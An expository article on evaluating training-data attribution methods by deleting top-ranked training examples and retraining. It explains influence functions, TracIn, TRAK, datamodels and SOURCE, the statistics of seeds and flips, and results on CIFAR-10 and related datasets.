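# Testing training-data attribution by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

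## What the removal test asks, and the methods it judges

Training-data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. An attribution method scores every training example by its estimated contribution to one output, and researchers use the scores to explain errors, find mislabelled examples and choose training data. A removal test, sometimes called a brittleness test, checks the scores by deleting the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model and measuring how the output changes.

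CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Suppose a neural network trained on all of them correctly labels a test photograph of a horse. An attribution method scores the training images, and most of the 100 it ranks highest show horses in a similar pose. The experimenter deletes those 100 images, 0.2% of the data, trains a new network on the other 49,900 with the same recipe, and tests it on the same photograph. If networks trained this way tend to label the horse a deer, the correct answer depended on the 100 images. If they still label it a horse, either the method picked the wrong images or no set of 100 images was necessary. The result for one photograph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so experimenters run several methods on the same photographs and compare them.

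Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining is meant to show what the model would have predicted without them. Looking at the top-ranked images does not answer this counterfactual question. They usually resemble the test image, but a network might have learned to recognize horses just as well from the thousands of horse images that remain. Success at practical uses of attribution does not answer it either. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that success at tasks such as detecting mislabelled data has no clear connection to predicting what retraining would do.

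### The quantities in the test

The query is the test example or generated output whose prediction the method attributes. For a classifier, the usual measure of that prediction is the margin, which is the logit (raw score) of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the horse photograph gets 6.1 for "horse" and 4.8 for "deer", the next-highest class, the margin is 1.3. A negative margin means the classifier mislabeled the example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, preferred the margin to recording only whether the answer was right because the margin also reflects confidence. For example, a fall from 5 to 0.5 is a large effect even though the predicted label stays the same.

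A flip occurs when a model that classified the query correctly misclassifies it after removal and retraining. The removal budget, k, is the number of top-scored training examples the experimenter deletes. In the horse example, k is 100.

Retraining also involves chance. The seed fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the initial weights and the batch order, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as one draw from a distribution of models determined by the training set. On this view, a flip in one retrained network proves little, since another seed might have produced the same error without any data being removed.

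Ilyas and colleagues build the averaging into their definition of data support. Write S for the training set, R for a set of removed examples, and f(q; S∖R) for the margin on query q of a model trained without R. Then

SUPPORT(q) = the smallest R ⊂ S such that E[ f(q; S∖R) ] < 0,

where E is the average over seeds. In words, it is the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes the retrained model misclassify the query on average. The average is over margins and not over votes. Three retrained networks with margins of 2.0, −0.3 and −0.5 have a mean of 0.4, so the query has not flipped by this definition, although two of the three get it wrong. An average also conceals changes in spread: Mlodozeniec and colleagues found digit images whose removal strongly changed the variance of the output between runs while barely moving its mean.

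Computing the data support of a CIFAR-10 image exactly is infeasible because it would require retraining on too many subsets of the training data. An attribution method supplies a candidate set instead. If retraining confirms that removing this set flips the model's prediction on the query image, the set's size is an upper bound on the size of the data support. A method that flips the prediction with fewer removals gives a tighter bound.

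### How the methods compute their scores

The most direct way to score a training example is to delete it, retrain the model, and record the change in the query's output. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Scoring every training example in CIFAR-10 this way takes 50,000 extra training runs, even with a single seed. Several of the methods below are designed to estimate the same change without retraining.

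Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The idea is to reduce the weight of one training example z very slightly, work out how the best parameters would shift, and extrapolate to full removal. With loss as the measured output, the score is

score(z) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, ∇L(q) is the gradient on the query q, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Dividing H⁻¹∇L(z) by the number of training examples gives the shift in parameters that removing z would cause, and multiplying that shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. A high score means that removal is predicted to raise the loss. If the margin replaces the loss, the sign reverses, because removing a helpful example lowers the margin. The derivation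 assumes that training has a single best solution and reaches it. Logistic regression meets that condition, and its predicted changes agree well with real retraining, as ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* recounts; the agreement is worse for a convolutional network. Neural networks also have Hessians too large to invert directly, so practical versions add a stabilising term and approximate H.

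TracIn drops the Hessian. It credits a training example with the progress that gradient steps on that example made on the query. In the idealised version, training uses one example per step and the method adds up the actual changes in the query's loss. The practical version works from checkpoints, copies of the parameters that the experimenter saves during training:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ),

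where θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on q. This is easy to compute, but it measures what happened along one training run, and Bae and colleagues regard its link to the effect of removal as unclear.

*TRAK* (2023) treats the network as if it were a logistic regression. It takes as output the log-odds of the correct class and approximates this output as a linear function of the parameters around their trained values, so that each example's gradient plays the part of its input features. Because a network may have millions of parameters, the method multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a few thousand numbers, φ(z). A standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression then gives

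score(z) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p(z)),

where Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples and p(z) is the probability the model gives to the correct label of z. The expression has the same shape as an influence function, with an extra factor that reduces the score of training examples the model already fits confidently. TRAK averages these quantities over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. The compression has a price. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), an analysis of the method's approximations one at a time, strong compression did more damage to the ranking than the leave-one-out formula: some training examples identical to the query received smaller scores than some unrelated ones. An error of that kind matters a great deal in a removal test, which uses nothing but the top of the ranking.

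Datamodels start from retraining results and work backwards. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at about 17 seconds each, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. For each query they then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from a list of zeros and ones, vᵢ, marking which training examples network i had seen:

minimise over w: (1/m) Σᵢ ( w · vᵢ − f(q; Sᵢ) )² + λ‖w‖₁.

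The sum runs over m networks, Sᵢ is the subset used to train network i, and each training example's score is its weight in w. The penalty λ‖w‖₁ pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the data. The predicted effect of deleting a set is the sum of its members' weights, so the set of size k with the largest predicted effect is the k examples with the largest weights. All queries share the same pool of networks, but training them takes far too much compute for large models.

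Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE for networks that stop training before they settle, or that train in several stages on different data. It starts from what actually happens in gradient descent. A small change in the parameters at one step carries over to the next step multiplied by I − ηH, so the effect of an example on the final model is its gradient, times the learning rate, times the product of these factors over all later steps. Following that chain exactly means storing every step. SOURCE instead cuts the run into a few segments (three in most of their experiments) and treats the average gradient ḡ and Hessian H̄ as constant within each. A segment of K steps then contributes a parameter shift proportional to

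(I − exp(−ηKH̄)) H̄⁻¹ ḡ,

and each later segment multiplies the shift by its own exp(−ηKH̄). Where the loss curves steeply, the exponential vanishes and H̄⁻¹ḡ remains, which is the influence function again. Where the loss is nearly flat, the expression approaches ηKḡ, because training has had no time to converge in that direction. With six checkpoints, SOURCE costs about six times as much as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation.

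Feature similarity is much simpler. The experimenter passes the query and each training example through the network, takes the activations of the last hidden layer, and scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its activations and the query's. The score does not estimate the effect of removing an example, and it cannot identify training examples that harm the prediction. But the method needs only one pass per example, and it serves as a baseline for the more elaborate methods.

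### Why deleting one example at a time is a poor check

For neural networks, leave-one-out retraining mostly measures noise, though it seems like the natural standard for all these scores. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks on roughly 1,000 images or fewer to distinguish two handwritten digits or two handwritten letters. They computed true leave-one-out effects from one set of initial weights, then from another, and found that the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. An attribution method that perfectly reproduced the first set of effects would therefore have been almost useless for predicting the second.

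Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated the same problem as a significance test. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the effect of deleting the training image differed reliably from zero across ten random initialisations and five late checkpoints from each run. The average p-value was 0.331 on a three-digit task with 150 training images and 0.692 on 500 images from CIFAR-10, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Holding the initial weights fixed and varying only the batches lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation caused much of the noise. These training sets are tiny, and a single image would have even less effect in a set of 50,000.

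Removing a group of examples can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to detect an effect. Suppose the margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting one image lowers it by 0.01. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of √(2/n), so it takes 20,000 runs on each side to bring the error down to the size of the effect. If 100 such deletions together lower the margin by 1, two runs on each side are enough to do the same. The noise in this example is realistic. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared networks trained on different random halves of CIFAR-10 and found that, for the median query, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. The ratio was much lower for two language models that started from fixed pretrained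 weights: 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

Averaging over many seeds reduces the noise in a single-example check, but it requires too many training runs for anything beyond small experiments. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution for large datasets, needed 2,550 runs to measure the effects of 50 deletions with 50 seeds each, even though each run with a deletion shared its initial weights and batch order with a run on the full data.

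Single deletions can also mislead even without noise. K and Søgaard describe a classifier whose boundary depends on two neighbouring training points of the same class. Deleting either one barely moves the boundary, because the other holds it in place, but deleting both moves it completely. Both points would look unimportant by their leave-one-out scores. The effect of removing a group may therefore differ from the sum of the separate effects, and the difference can be found only by removing the group.

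The most common experiment of that sort is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of the data each time, and retrains models on each subset. For each query, it adds up a method's scores within each subset and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' average outputs. It then averages the correlations over queries. Because its subsets are random, the LDS evaluates a method's scores across the whole training set, whereas a removal test deletes a set chosen for one query and so depends on whether the method ranked the right examples at the very top.

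## How a removal test is run, step by step

A removal test uses a ranking of training examples to predict that a model retrained without the top k will get a given query wrong. Retraining the model can then contradict that prediction. The test was already standard in the attribution literature when *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) used the version described below.

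1. Train a base model on the full training set.
2. Choose queries from the test examples that the base model classifies correctly. Tailor and colleagues used 100 images from CIFAR-10, 100 from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 50 items from RTE, a text dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.
3. For each query, rank the training examples with the attribution method.
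4. Delete the top k and retrain from scratch.
5. Run the retrained model on the query and record whether it now gives a wrong answer.
6. Repeat with larger values of k, and plot the share of queries flipped against k.

The plot is the brittleness curve. Because each query has its own list of deletions, it needs its own retrained models, so the test takes a lot of compute. The steps also leave some choices open, such as which values of k to try, how many seeds to train for each, and what counts as a wrong answer when the seeds disagree. Papers make these choices differently, so their curves are not directly comparable.

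Suppose a test has four queries and a largest budget of 1,280. One query flips at 128 removals, another at 640, and two never flip. The curve stays at zero up to 128, rises to 25%, and rises again to 50% at 640. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, reduce such a curve to one number, the area under it. If K is the largest budget and s is a query's estimated support, the area as a fraction of its maximum is

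area = average over queries of max(0, 1 − s/K).

The four queries contribute 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the area is 0.35. A better ranking flips more queries or flips them sooner, which raises the area. But the area depends on K, and it changes little when an already small support gets smaller. Cutting a query's support from 40 to 10 adds only 0.023 to that query's contribution. The area also doesn't show whether two curves cross. In one comparison by Singla and colleagues, the similarity measure with the lower curve overall did better than the other below 200 removals.

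### Finding the flip on a grid

Ilyas and colleagues try eight values of k, the number of examples removed, for every query, doubling from 10 to 1,280. They train 20 networks at each value, or 10 when the ranking comes from a baseline method, and average the margins. They assume that the average margin never rises as k grows, and their plots for individual images support this. They use isotonic regression to fit the closest sequence that never rises, and join its points with straight lines. They estimate the support size as the k at which this line reaches zero, rounded up.

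Here is an invented query with plausible margins:

| Examples removed (k) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −4.0 |
| Fitted margin | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −4.0 |

The rise from 1.9 to 2.1 must be noise if the assumption holds, so the fit replaces both values with their mean. The margin changes sign between 80 and 160 removals, and the line between those two points reaches zero at

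80 + 80 × 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 107.

No network has been trained without exactly those 107 examples, so the estimate needs checking. When Ilyas and colleagues deleted the estimated number of images for each query and retrained, the networks misclassified only 67% of the queries on average. The estimate is the point where the expected margin is zero, so a fresh set of networks can easily land on either side of it. They therefore deleted 20% more examples than estimated, taking the next ones in the ranking, and the figure rose to 92%. They report this larger number of examples. For the invented query it is 107 × 1.2, or 128, where the fitted line is at −0.32.

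The error in the estimated crossing depends on how steeply the margin falls. In the example, the margin falls by 0.015 per image removed between 80 and 160 removals. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 20 runs has a standard error of 0.22, which moves the crossing by about 15 images. Adding 20%, or 21 images, covers this. If the ranking lowered the margin a third as fast, the same noise would move the crossing by about 45 images. This may partly explain why the baseline methods did worse at this stage, with retraining confirming their estimates for only 60% of images. Their removals had smaller effects on the margin, and each average used half as many networks.

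### Why the answer is an upper bound

The grid search tests the top 10 images, the top 20, and so on, so each set contains the previous one. A confirmed flip after deleting 128 images therefore shows only that the data support has at most 128 members, and it could have far fewer. CIFAR-10 has more than 10³³⁰ subsets of 107 images, and the search covered only one of them, the 107 top-ranked images.

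More seeds or a finer grid would locate the crossing along one ranking more exactly, but a different ranking could still cross earlier. The bound also applies only to queries that pass the check, so the reported number is not a bound for the 8% of images that the networks still classified correctly after the extra deletions.

A query that survives all eight budgets gives even less information. Its estimated support under that ranking is larger than 1,280, but its true data support could still be 50. To put a lower limit on the support, an experimenter would have to rule out every smaller set, which retraining along one ranking cannot do. The curve for a method is therefore a lower bound on the share of queries that depend on k or fewer examples, subject to noise in the retraining.

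### Bisection, and stopping at the first flip

Singla and colleagues replace the grid with bisection. They start by deleting all 1,280 examples and training five networks. If more than half of the networks still classify the query correctly, they stop and count the query as not flipped. Otherwise they test the midpoint of the remaining range, keep the half that must contain the flip, and repeat until they have tested seven midpoints.

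Suppose the prediction for a query flips whenever at least 107 of its top-ranked examples are missing from the training data. The search starts with a range of 1,280 examples and halves it with each test. The prediction flips with 640, 320 and 160 examples removed, doesn't flip with 80, flips with 120, doesn't flip with 100, and flips with 110. These seven tests narrow the range to 10 examples, between 100 and 110, and the search returns 110. The result needs no interpolation because the networks failed when retrained without exactly that many examples.

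Bisection, like the grid, assumes that deleting more of the ranking never helps the query, and it cannot correct a wrong result. If the five networks happen to fail at 80, the search never goes back above 80 and returns 80. The risk is greater in the test on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where Singla and colleagues trained a single network at each step because of the computation required.

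Bae and colleagues try six removal budgets in increasing order, retraining with three seeds at each. They stop testing a query once the retrained networks misclassify it on average. Their curve therefore shows the share of queries flipped by removing at most k examples, and a query's estimated support is the first budget at which it flipped.

| | Ilyas and colleagues | Singla and colleagues | Bae and colleagues |
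|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes tested | 8, doubling from 10 to 1,280 | 1,280, then 7 midpoints | 6, in increasing order, up to the first flip |
| Networks per size | 20 (10 for baselines) | 5 (1 on ImageNet) | 3 |
| Rule for a flip | average margin below zero | most networks wrong | wrong on average |
| Most networks per query | 160 | 40 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 queries | 300 (100 for baselines) | 100 | 100 |
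| Most networks per method | 48,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 |

Singla and colleagues report training 35 networks per query and 3,500 in all, which leaves out the opening test at 1,280. The total for the grid likewise leaves out the runs that check the estimates. At about 34 seconds for a run on the full data (twice the 17 seconds that Ilyas and colleagues report for half of it), 48,000 networks take about 19 days on one of their graphics processors. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a binary search would be more efficient and chose the grid for simplicity. The grid also gives the margin at every size, not only the size at which the prediction flips.

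Each ranking requires its own set of networks, so comparing six rankings with the three-seed design means training up to 10,800 networks per dataset. Early stopping reduces that number, most of all for the rankings that work best.

Some substitutes take less compute but test something slightly different. With datamodels, an experimenter can estimate how many examples to remove without retraining, by adding up the largest weights until their sum exceeds the query's average margin. Ilyas and colleagues found that these estimates correlate strongly with the ones from retraining. But the shortcut assumes that the weights are right, which is what the removal test is supposed to check.

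Tests on language models usually reduce the number of retraining runs by building one ranking for a whole group of queries. *Daunce* (2025), which introduces an attribution method of the same name, fine-tunes a language model on the examples left after each deletion and counts how many of the originally solved test questions it now gets wrong. Separate deletions for each of M questions, at l deletion sizes and with three seeds, would take 3 × M × l fine-tuning runs. With shared deletions, the number of runs doesn't grow with M. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) sums each training example's scores over 50 passages of validation text, then deletes the 50 to 300 highest-scoring examples in steps of 50. This takes six runs per seed, compared with 300 for separate rankings. The shared ranking identifies examples that matter to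 the group as a whole, so it could pass the test while being wrong about most individual passages.

### What counts as a flip

The average margin can be below zero even when most networks classify the example correctly, and vice versa. If margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the two rules agree in the long run, because a mean below zero implies that more than half of the runs are below zero. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on one subset of CIFAR-10 and found margins consistent with a normal distribution, so on that dataset the choice of rule should matter little when there are many seeds. With few seeds, the average is the better measure. A majority vote uses only the sign of each margin, so when the average margin is near zero, the vote needs about 1.6 times as many networks for the same precision.

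Counting flips makes the result depend on each query's starting margin. Suppose deletion lowers one query's margin from 1.3 to −0.1 and another's from 8 to 3. Only the first query flips, although the second lost more than three times as much margin. A brittleness curve therefore reflects the mix of easy and hard queries as well as the quality of the ranking. The drop in margin does not have this problem, but a large average drop can come mostly from queries whose predicted label never changes. Ilyas and colleagues report both measures, calculating the drop from an average over 10,000 networks trained on all the data. Someone who wants to know whether a decision depended on certain data needs the flips, while the drop uses more of the information in each run and is better suited to comparing methods.

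The choice can even change which examples a perfect method would rank first. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an attribution score as the answer to a three-part question, which they call a specification: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the process that produces the new model. To separate the role of the specification from estimation error, they used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, where training has one optimum and they could compute the effects accurately. They varied one part at a time and compared the rankings.

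When the change to the data and the training process were held fixed, the loss on the query gave the same ranking as a soft margin, which takes all the wrong classes into account, because each is a monotonic function of the other. The margin against only the highest wrong class gave a significantly different ranking, and so did the correct class's logit. Deleting an example also gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and the difference grew with the size of the increase. The choice of training process had the largest effect. Rankings from a single gradient step had almost no correlation with those from a full re-optimisation in the form that influence functions assume.

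A removal test deletes a group of examples, retrains the model, and measures the margin or the label. An attribution method may accurately estimate something else and still do badly on this test. Li and colleagues call this a specification mismatch and distinguish it from approximation error, where a method estimates the right quantity inaccurately. A low curve alone does not show which of the two occurred. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch for their own method, which ranks examples by how much uncertainty about the query their removal would create. They included the removal test because researchers in the field expect it, and note that their criterion relates to accuracy only indirectly.

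A majority vote can miss a change in spread, just as an average can. Suppose the margins of networks trained on all the data have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so almost none misclassify the query. After a deletion, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1.5. About a quarter of the new networks are now wrong, but the test detects no effect because the average margin is unchanged and most networks are still right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the influence of an example as the difference between the distributions of outcomes with and without it. They allow different measures of that difference, such as the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

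These measures can differ on which examples are most influential. In their small regression problem, the data point with the largest effect on the mean was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. They recommend extending the LDS in the same way. A removal test could also be extended with almost no extra work, since the experimenter has already trained the networks and only needs to report all their margins instead of just the average.

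### Which queries enter, and how noise adds flips

If each query is checked on only one base model, some will pass because that model got them right by luck. A query that networks trained on the full data classify correctly 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, but a new network will then get it wrong 40% of the time even if no training examples are removed. Bae and colleagues require a correct answer from all five of their initial seeds, which lowers this query's chance of passing to 8%. With the three seeds that *Daunce* uses, the chance is 22%.

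For CIFAR-10, Ilyas et al. and Singla et al. drew test images at random within each class. Their networks are about 93% accurate, so a typical draw of 100 includes about seven images that the networks misclassify before any deletion. These appear on the curve as flips at the smallest removal sizes. A strict filter, which keeps only images that the model reliably gets right, removes them, but it also removes many predictions that depend on a few examples. The filtered curve will therefore tend to lie below a curve for test images in general.

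Stopping at the first flip biases the cumulative count upward. If noise hides a real flip at one budget, the query is tested again at the next, but a false flip ends testing for that query. Noise can therefore only add flips to the count, and it adds more when there are more budgets.

The effect can be large with few seeds. Suppose deletion leaves a query's expected margin at 0.5 for all six budgets, so that it never truly flips, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1. The average of three runs falls below zero 19% of the time. Over six independent attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is

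1 − (1 − 0.19)⁶ ≈ 0.72.

With 20 seeds per budget, the same query would have a 7% chance of a false flip. The example is deliberately unfavourable, since most queries that five networks all classified correctly have margins larger than 0.5. But a ranking that moves many queries close to the boundary without flipping them will still produce a good number of false flips. Running the whole test several times and averaging the curves narrows the error bars but does not remove the excess, because every curve contains the same excess.

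The experimenter can address false flips in two ways. One is to retrain with a fresh set of seeds at the removal size where the flip occurred, much as Ilyas and colleagues do when they check their estimates. In the example, a false flip would pass this second check only 19% of the time. The other is to remove random examples under the same rules, with the same seeds and early stopping, and count how many flips occur. Bae and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, which removes random examples from the query's own class.

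### What stays fixed when the data shrink

When the training set is smaller, retraining with "the same recipe" could mean keeping the same number of epochs (passes through the data) or the same number of gradient steps. Most removal tests keep the number of epochs and the batch size, so the number of steps falls. This hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where training on all 50,000 images for 24 epochs in batches of 512 takes about 2,340 steps, and removing 1,280 images reduces that by 2.6%.

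If the number of epochs is fixed, removing a given number of examples cuts a much larger share of the training steps when the training set is small. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) runs a removal test on a small network trained on 500 examples. Deleting 50 of them at a fixed number of epochs would remove a tenth of the steps, and part of any fall in the margin could come from the shorter training. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* keeps the epochs at three and the batch size at eight, so its language model takes fewer steps as more text is removed.

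The alternative is to fix the number of steps. The model then trains for just as long but sees each remaining example more often, which could strengthen what it learns from them about the query. Neither choice completely isolates the effect of deleting the data. Deleting the same number of random examples shortens training by the same amount, so the difference between the two curves is more informative than either curve alone.

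Even with a fixed seed and batch size, deleting one example changes the contents of the batches from that point on, because the examples after it move up. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that such small changes can lead training to a very different solution, even from identical initial weights. Leaving the deleted examples in their batches with a weight of zero prevents the shift. It also preserves the number of steps, although some batches then contain fewer active examples.

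Even so, a paired run of that kind only shows how one particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this single-model attribution. With every random choice fixed, the model's behavior is an exact function of the data, and in principle one retraining reveals it. A test averaged over seeds measures what the training procedure tends to produce. Someone investigating a mistake by one deployed model may want the single-model result, but a ranking that predicts it won't necessarily predict the average.

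Mlodozeniec and colleagues found some evidence that influence functions predict the average effect of removal across training seeds better than the effect on a single run. To improve a vision transformer's accuracy, they removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal influence functions predicted would help most. In one version, they chose a separate set for each seed, using the model trained with that seed, and then retrained with the same seed. In the other, they chose the images by averaging the predictions over ten seeds. Averaging improved accuracy more, even though each seed-specific set was chosen using the same seed it was tested with.

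## Image classifiers: how many removals each method needs

Ilyas and colleagues found that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images they studied, removing 250 or fewer training images, chosen using datamodel rankings, made retrained networks misclassify the test image. They studied 300 test images, 30 from each class, and used a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. They estimated that removing fewer than 100 training images would be enough for more than a quarter of the test images, and fewer than 40 would be enough for 20%.

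Those 250 images are 0.5% of the training set, but the paper gives 0.4%, which would be 200 images. Its introduction also says that fewer than 200 are enough for half of the test images. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap between methods. The best baseline ranking needed more than 600 deletions to flip 20% of the images, at least 15 times as many as datamodels needed. This comparison understates the gap, because retraining confirmed over 90% of the datamodel estimates but only 60% of the baseline estimates.

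Both 20% figures include about 20 of the 300 images that the networks, at 93% accuracy, misclassify before any deletion. Of the 280 or so images they classify correctly, about 40, or 14%, had an estimated support below 40 training images. The gap between the methods remains, because the same images are misclassified at the start for every method.

### Whether the contest was even

Datamodels used far more computation than the baselines, which scored the training images from a single training run. Training the 300,000 networks for datamodels takes about 59 days on one graphics processor, not counting the regressions. That is 30 networks per image in the CIFAR-10 test set, fewer than the 160 that the removal test trains for one query. But that much computation would be hard to justify for only a handful of queries.

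Some of the datamodels' lead could come simply from averaging over many networks, which removes noise from a score. Ilyas and colleagues tested this for one baseline, the distance between last-layer activations, by averaging its rankings over as many as 1,000 networks. The resulting deletions lowered the margin no more than before, so noise did not explain this baseline's weaker results. Gradient methods may be different, because in later experiments by Bae and colleagues, averaging over ten networks greatly improved the LDS of influence functions and TRAK.

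Influence functions were also at a disadvantage because Ilyas and colleagues computed them only for the last layer's parameters, which treats everything the network learned in earlier layers as fixed. If a training image helped those earlier layers learn to detect hooves, its score would not reflect that. Among the baselines, TracIn lowered the margin most, followed by feature distance. TRAK and SOURCE did not exist yet, so the experiment is stronger evidence about datamodels and the single-run methods of 2022 than about gradient methods in general.

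It is also unclear how much of the lead would remain with fewer networks. A regression fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty predicted margins more accurately than one fitted to all 300,000 with no penalty, so accuracy depends heavily on the penalty. But that comparison used random halves of the data. A removal test depends on the few largest weights, which could take more networks to estimate well.

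Datamodels also predicted the effect of removing images that other methods chose, which is better evidence that they had found the right images. Ilyas and colleagues deleted sets of 10 to 1,280 images selected by datamodels, influence functions, TracIn or feature distance, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the datamodel weights in each set. The correlation was 0.96, so datamodels predicted both the large effects of removing their own selections and the small effects of removing the other methods' selections. Deleting up to 2,560 images whose weights were zero had a negligible effect, as predicted. For sets of up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the data, the results scattered more around the predictions, but the correlation stayed high.

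The same experiment on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images in 62 land-use classes, gave a correlation of 0.90. Flips would be a poor measure there because the networks are only 34% accurate, so about two-thirds of the queries are misclassified before any examples are removed. Most of the information comes from the change in margin.

### SOURCE against stronger baselines

Bae and colleagues used better implementations of the gradient methods. Their influence functions cover the convolutional layers as well as the last layer, and use EK-FAC, an approximation that breaks the Hessian into blocks small enough to invert. TracIn uses full, uncompressed gradients at six checkpoints. TRAK compresses each ResNet-9 gradient to 20,480 numbers. The fourth comparison method is feature similarity.

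The removal test covered four tasks, with 100 queries each: CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, FashionMNIST with a three-layer network, the sentence-pair task RTE with the language model BERT, and RotatedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by various angles. The FashionMNIST network was trained on about a tenth of the dataset to save computation. The results are curves showing the share of queries flipped. Removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE flipped more queries than removing those ranked highest by the four other methods.

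SOURCE's advantage was larger on RotatedMNIST, where training has two stages. The network first trains for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The queries come from the second group and the deleted examples from the first. SOURCE can follow an early example's effect through the later stage. Influence functions and TRAK cannot represent the order of training, so the experimenters pooled the two stages into one dataset for them. The pooled calculation assumes that the final network is optimal for all the digits, although the second stage may have undone some of what the network learned in the first.

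On CIFAR-10, the methods compared with SOURCE had full access to a network trained close to convergence, which suits influence functions much better. SOURCE's lead there is therefore more informative about ordinary classifiers. But with 100 queries, a share of queries near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The differences between methods are more precise than that because all the methods were tested on the same queries, though a small gap between two curves is still weak evidence.

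The comparison also leaves out datamodels. Bae and colleagues included a retraining-based method only in an additional FashionMNIST comparison, where it required 512 networks, and left it out elsewhere because of the compute required. Their curves do not show whether SOURCE comes close to the datamodel result of 40 deletions for 20% of queries, because they used only queries that five networks had classified correctly.

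### Why the LDS can give a different order

SOURCE consistently had a higher LDS than the baselines when scores came from a single network, and when scores were averaged over ten networks it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. The paper describes the methods for its removal test in their single-network form, so the number of networks may explain part of the disagreement between LDS and the removal test.

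The two tests can rank two methods differently even when both tests use the same scores from each method. Suppose 100 training images each raise a query's margin by 0.02, the other 49,900 each raise or lower it by 0.001, and these effects add up. Method A scores the 100 strong images correctly and gives every other image zero. Method B scores all the weak images correctly but only 50 of the strong ones, and gives the other 50 zero.

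In random halves of the data, the variance of the margin is proportional to the sum of the squared effects. The strong images contribute 100 × 0.02² = 0.04 and the weak ones 49,900 × 0.001² ≈ 0.05. The correlation between predicted and actual margins is then

method A: √(0.04 / 0.09) ≈ 0.67
method B: √(0.07 / 0.09) ≈ 0.88.

Method B scores clearly higher on the LDS, but deleting the top 100 images lowers the margin by 2.0 with method A's ranking and by about 1.05 with method B's. The weak images affect the LDS because there are so many of them, but they hardly affect a removal test.

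The two tests also retrain networks on different amounts of data. The LDS comparison across tasks used halves of the data, while a removal test on CIFAR-10 deletes a few per cent at most. In the ten-network comparison, TRAK's scores came from networks trained on random halves, and the other methods' scores from networks trained on all the data. Training on halves may have helped TRAK on the LDS, but it would not help predict what happens when 97% of the data remains.

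The LDS is popular partly because it can require less training than the removal test. For CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to compute the LDS (100 subsets with 20 seeds each), and the same networks can be used for every method and query. The removal test can take 1,800 networks for a single method.

### Ranking by lost information

Tailor and colleagues proposed a score in 2026 that does not estimate the change in the margin at all. They approximate the trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. Two images count as similar if the network's output has similar gradients on them. Write v(S) for the variance of the query's prediction given the training set S. The information lost by removing a set R is

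loss(R) = ½ log( v(S∖R) / v(S) ),

which is large if the model becomes much less certain about the query without R. A second score, information gain, measures how much certainty R would provide if it were the only training data:

gain(R) = ½ log( v(∅) / v(R) ).

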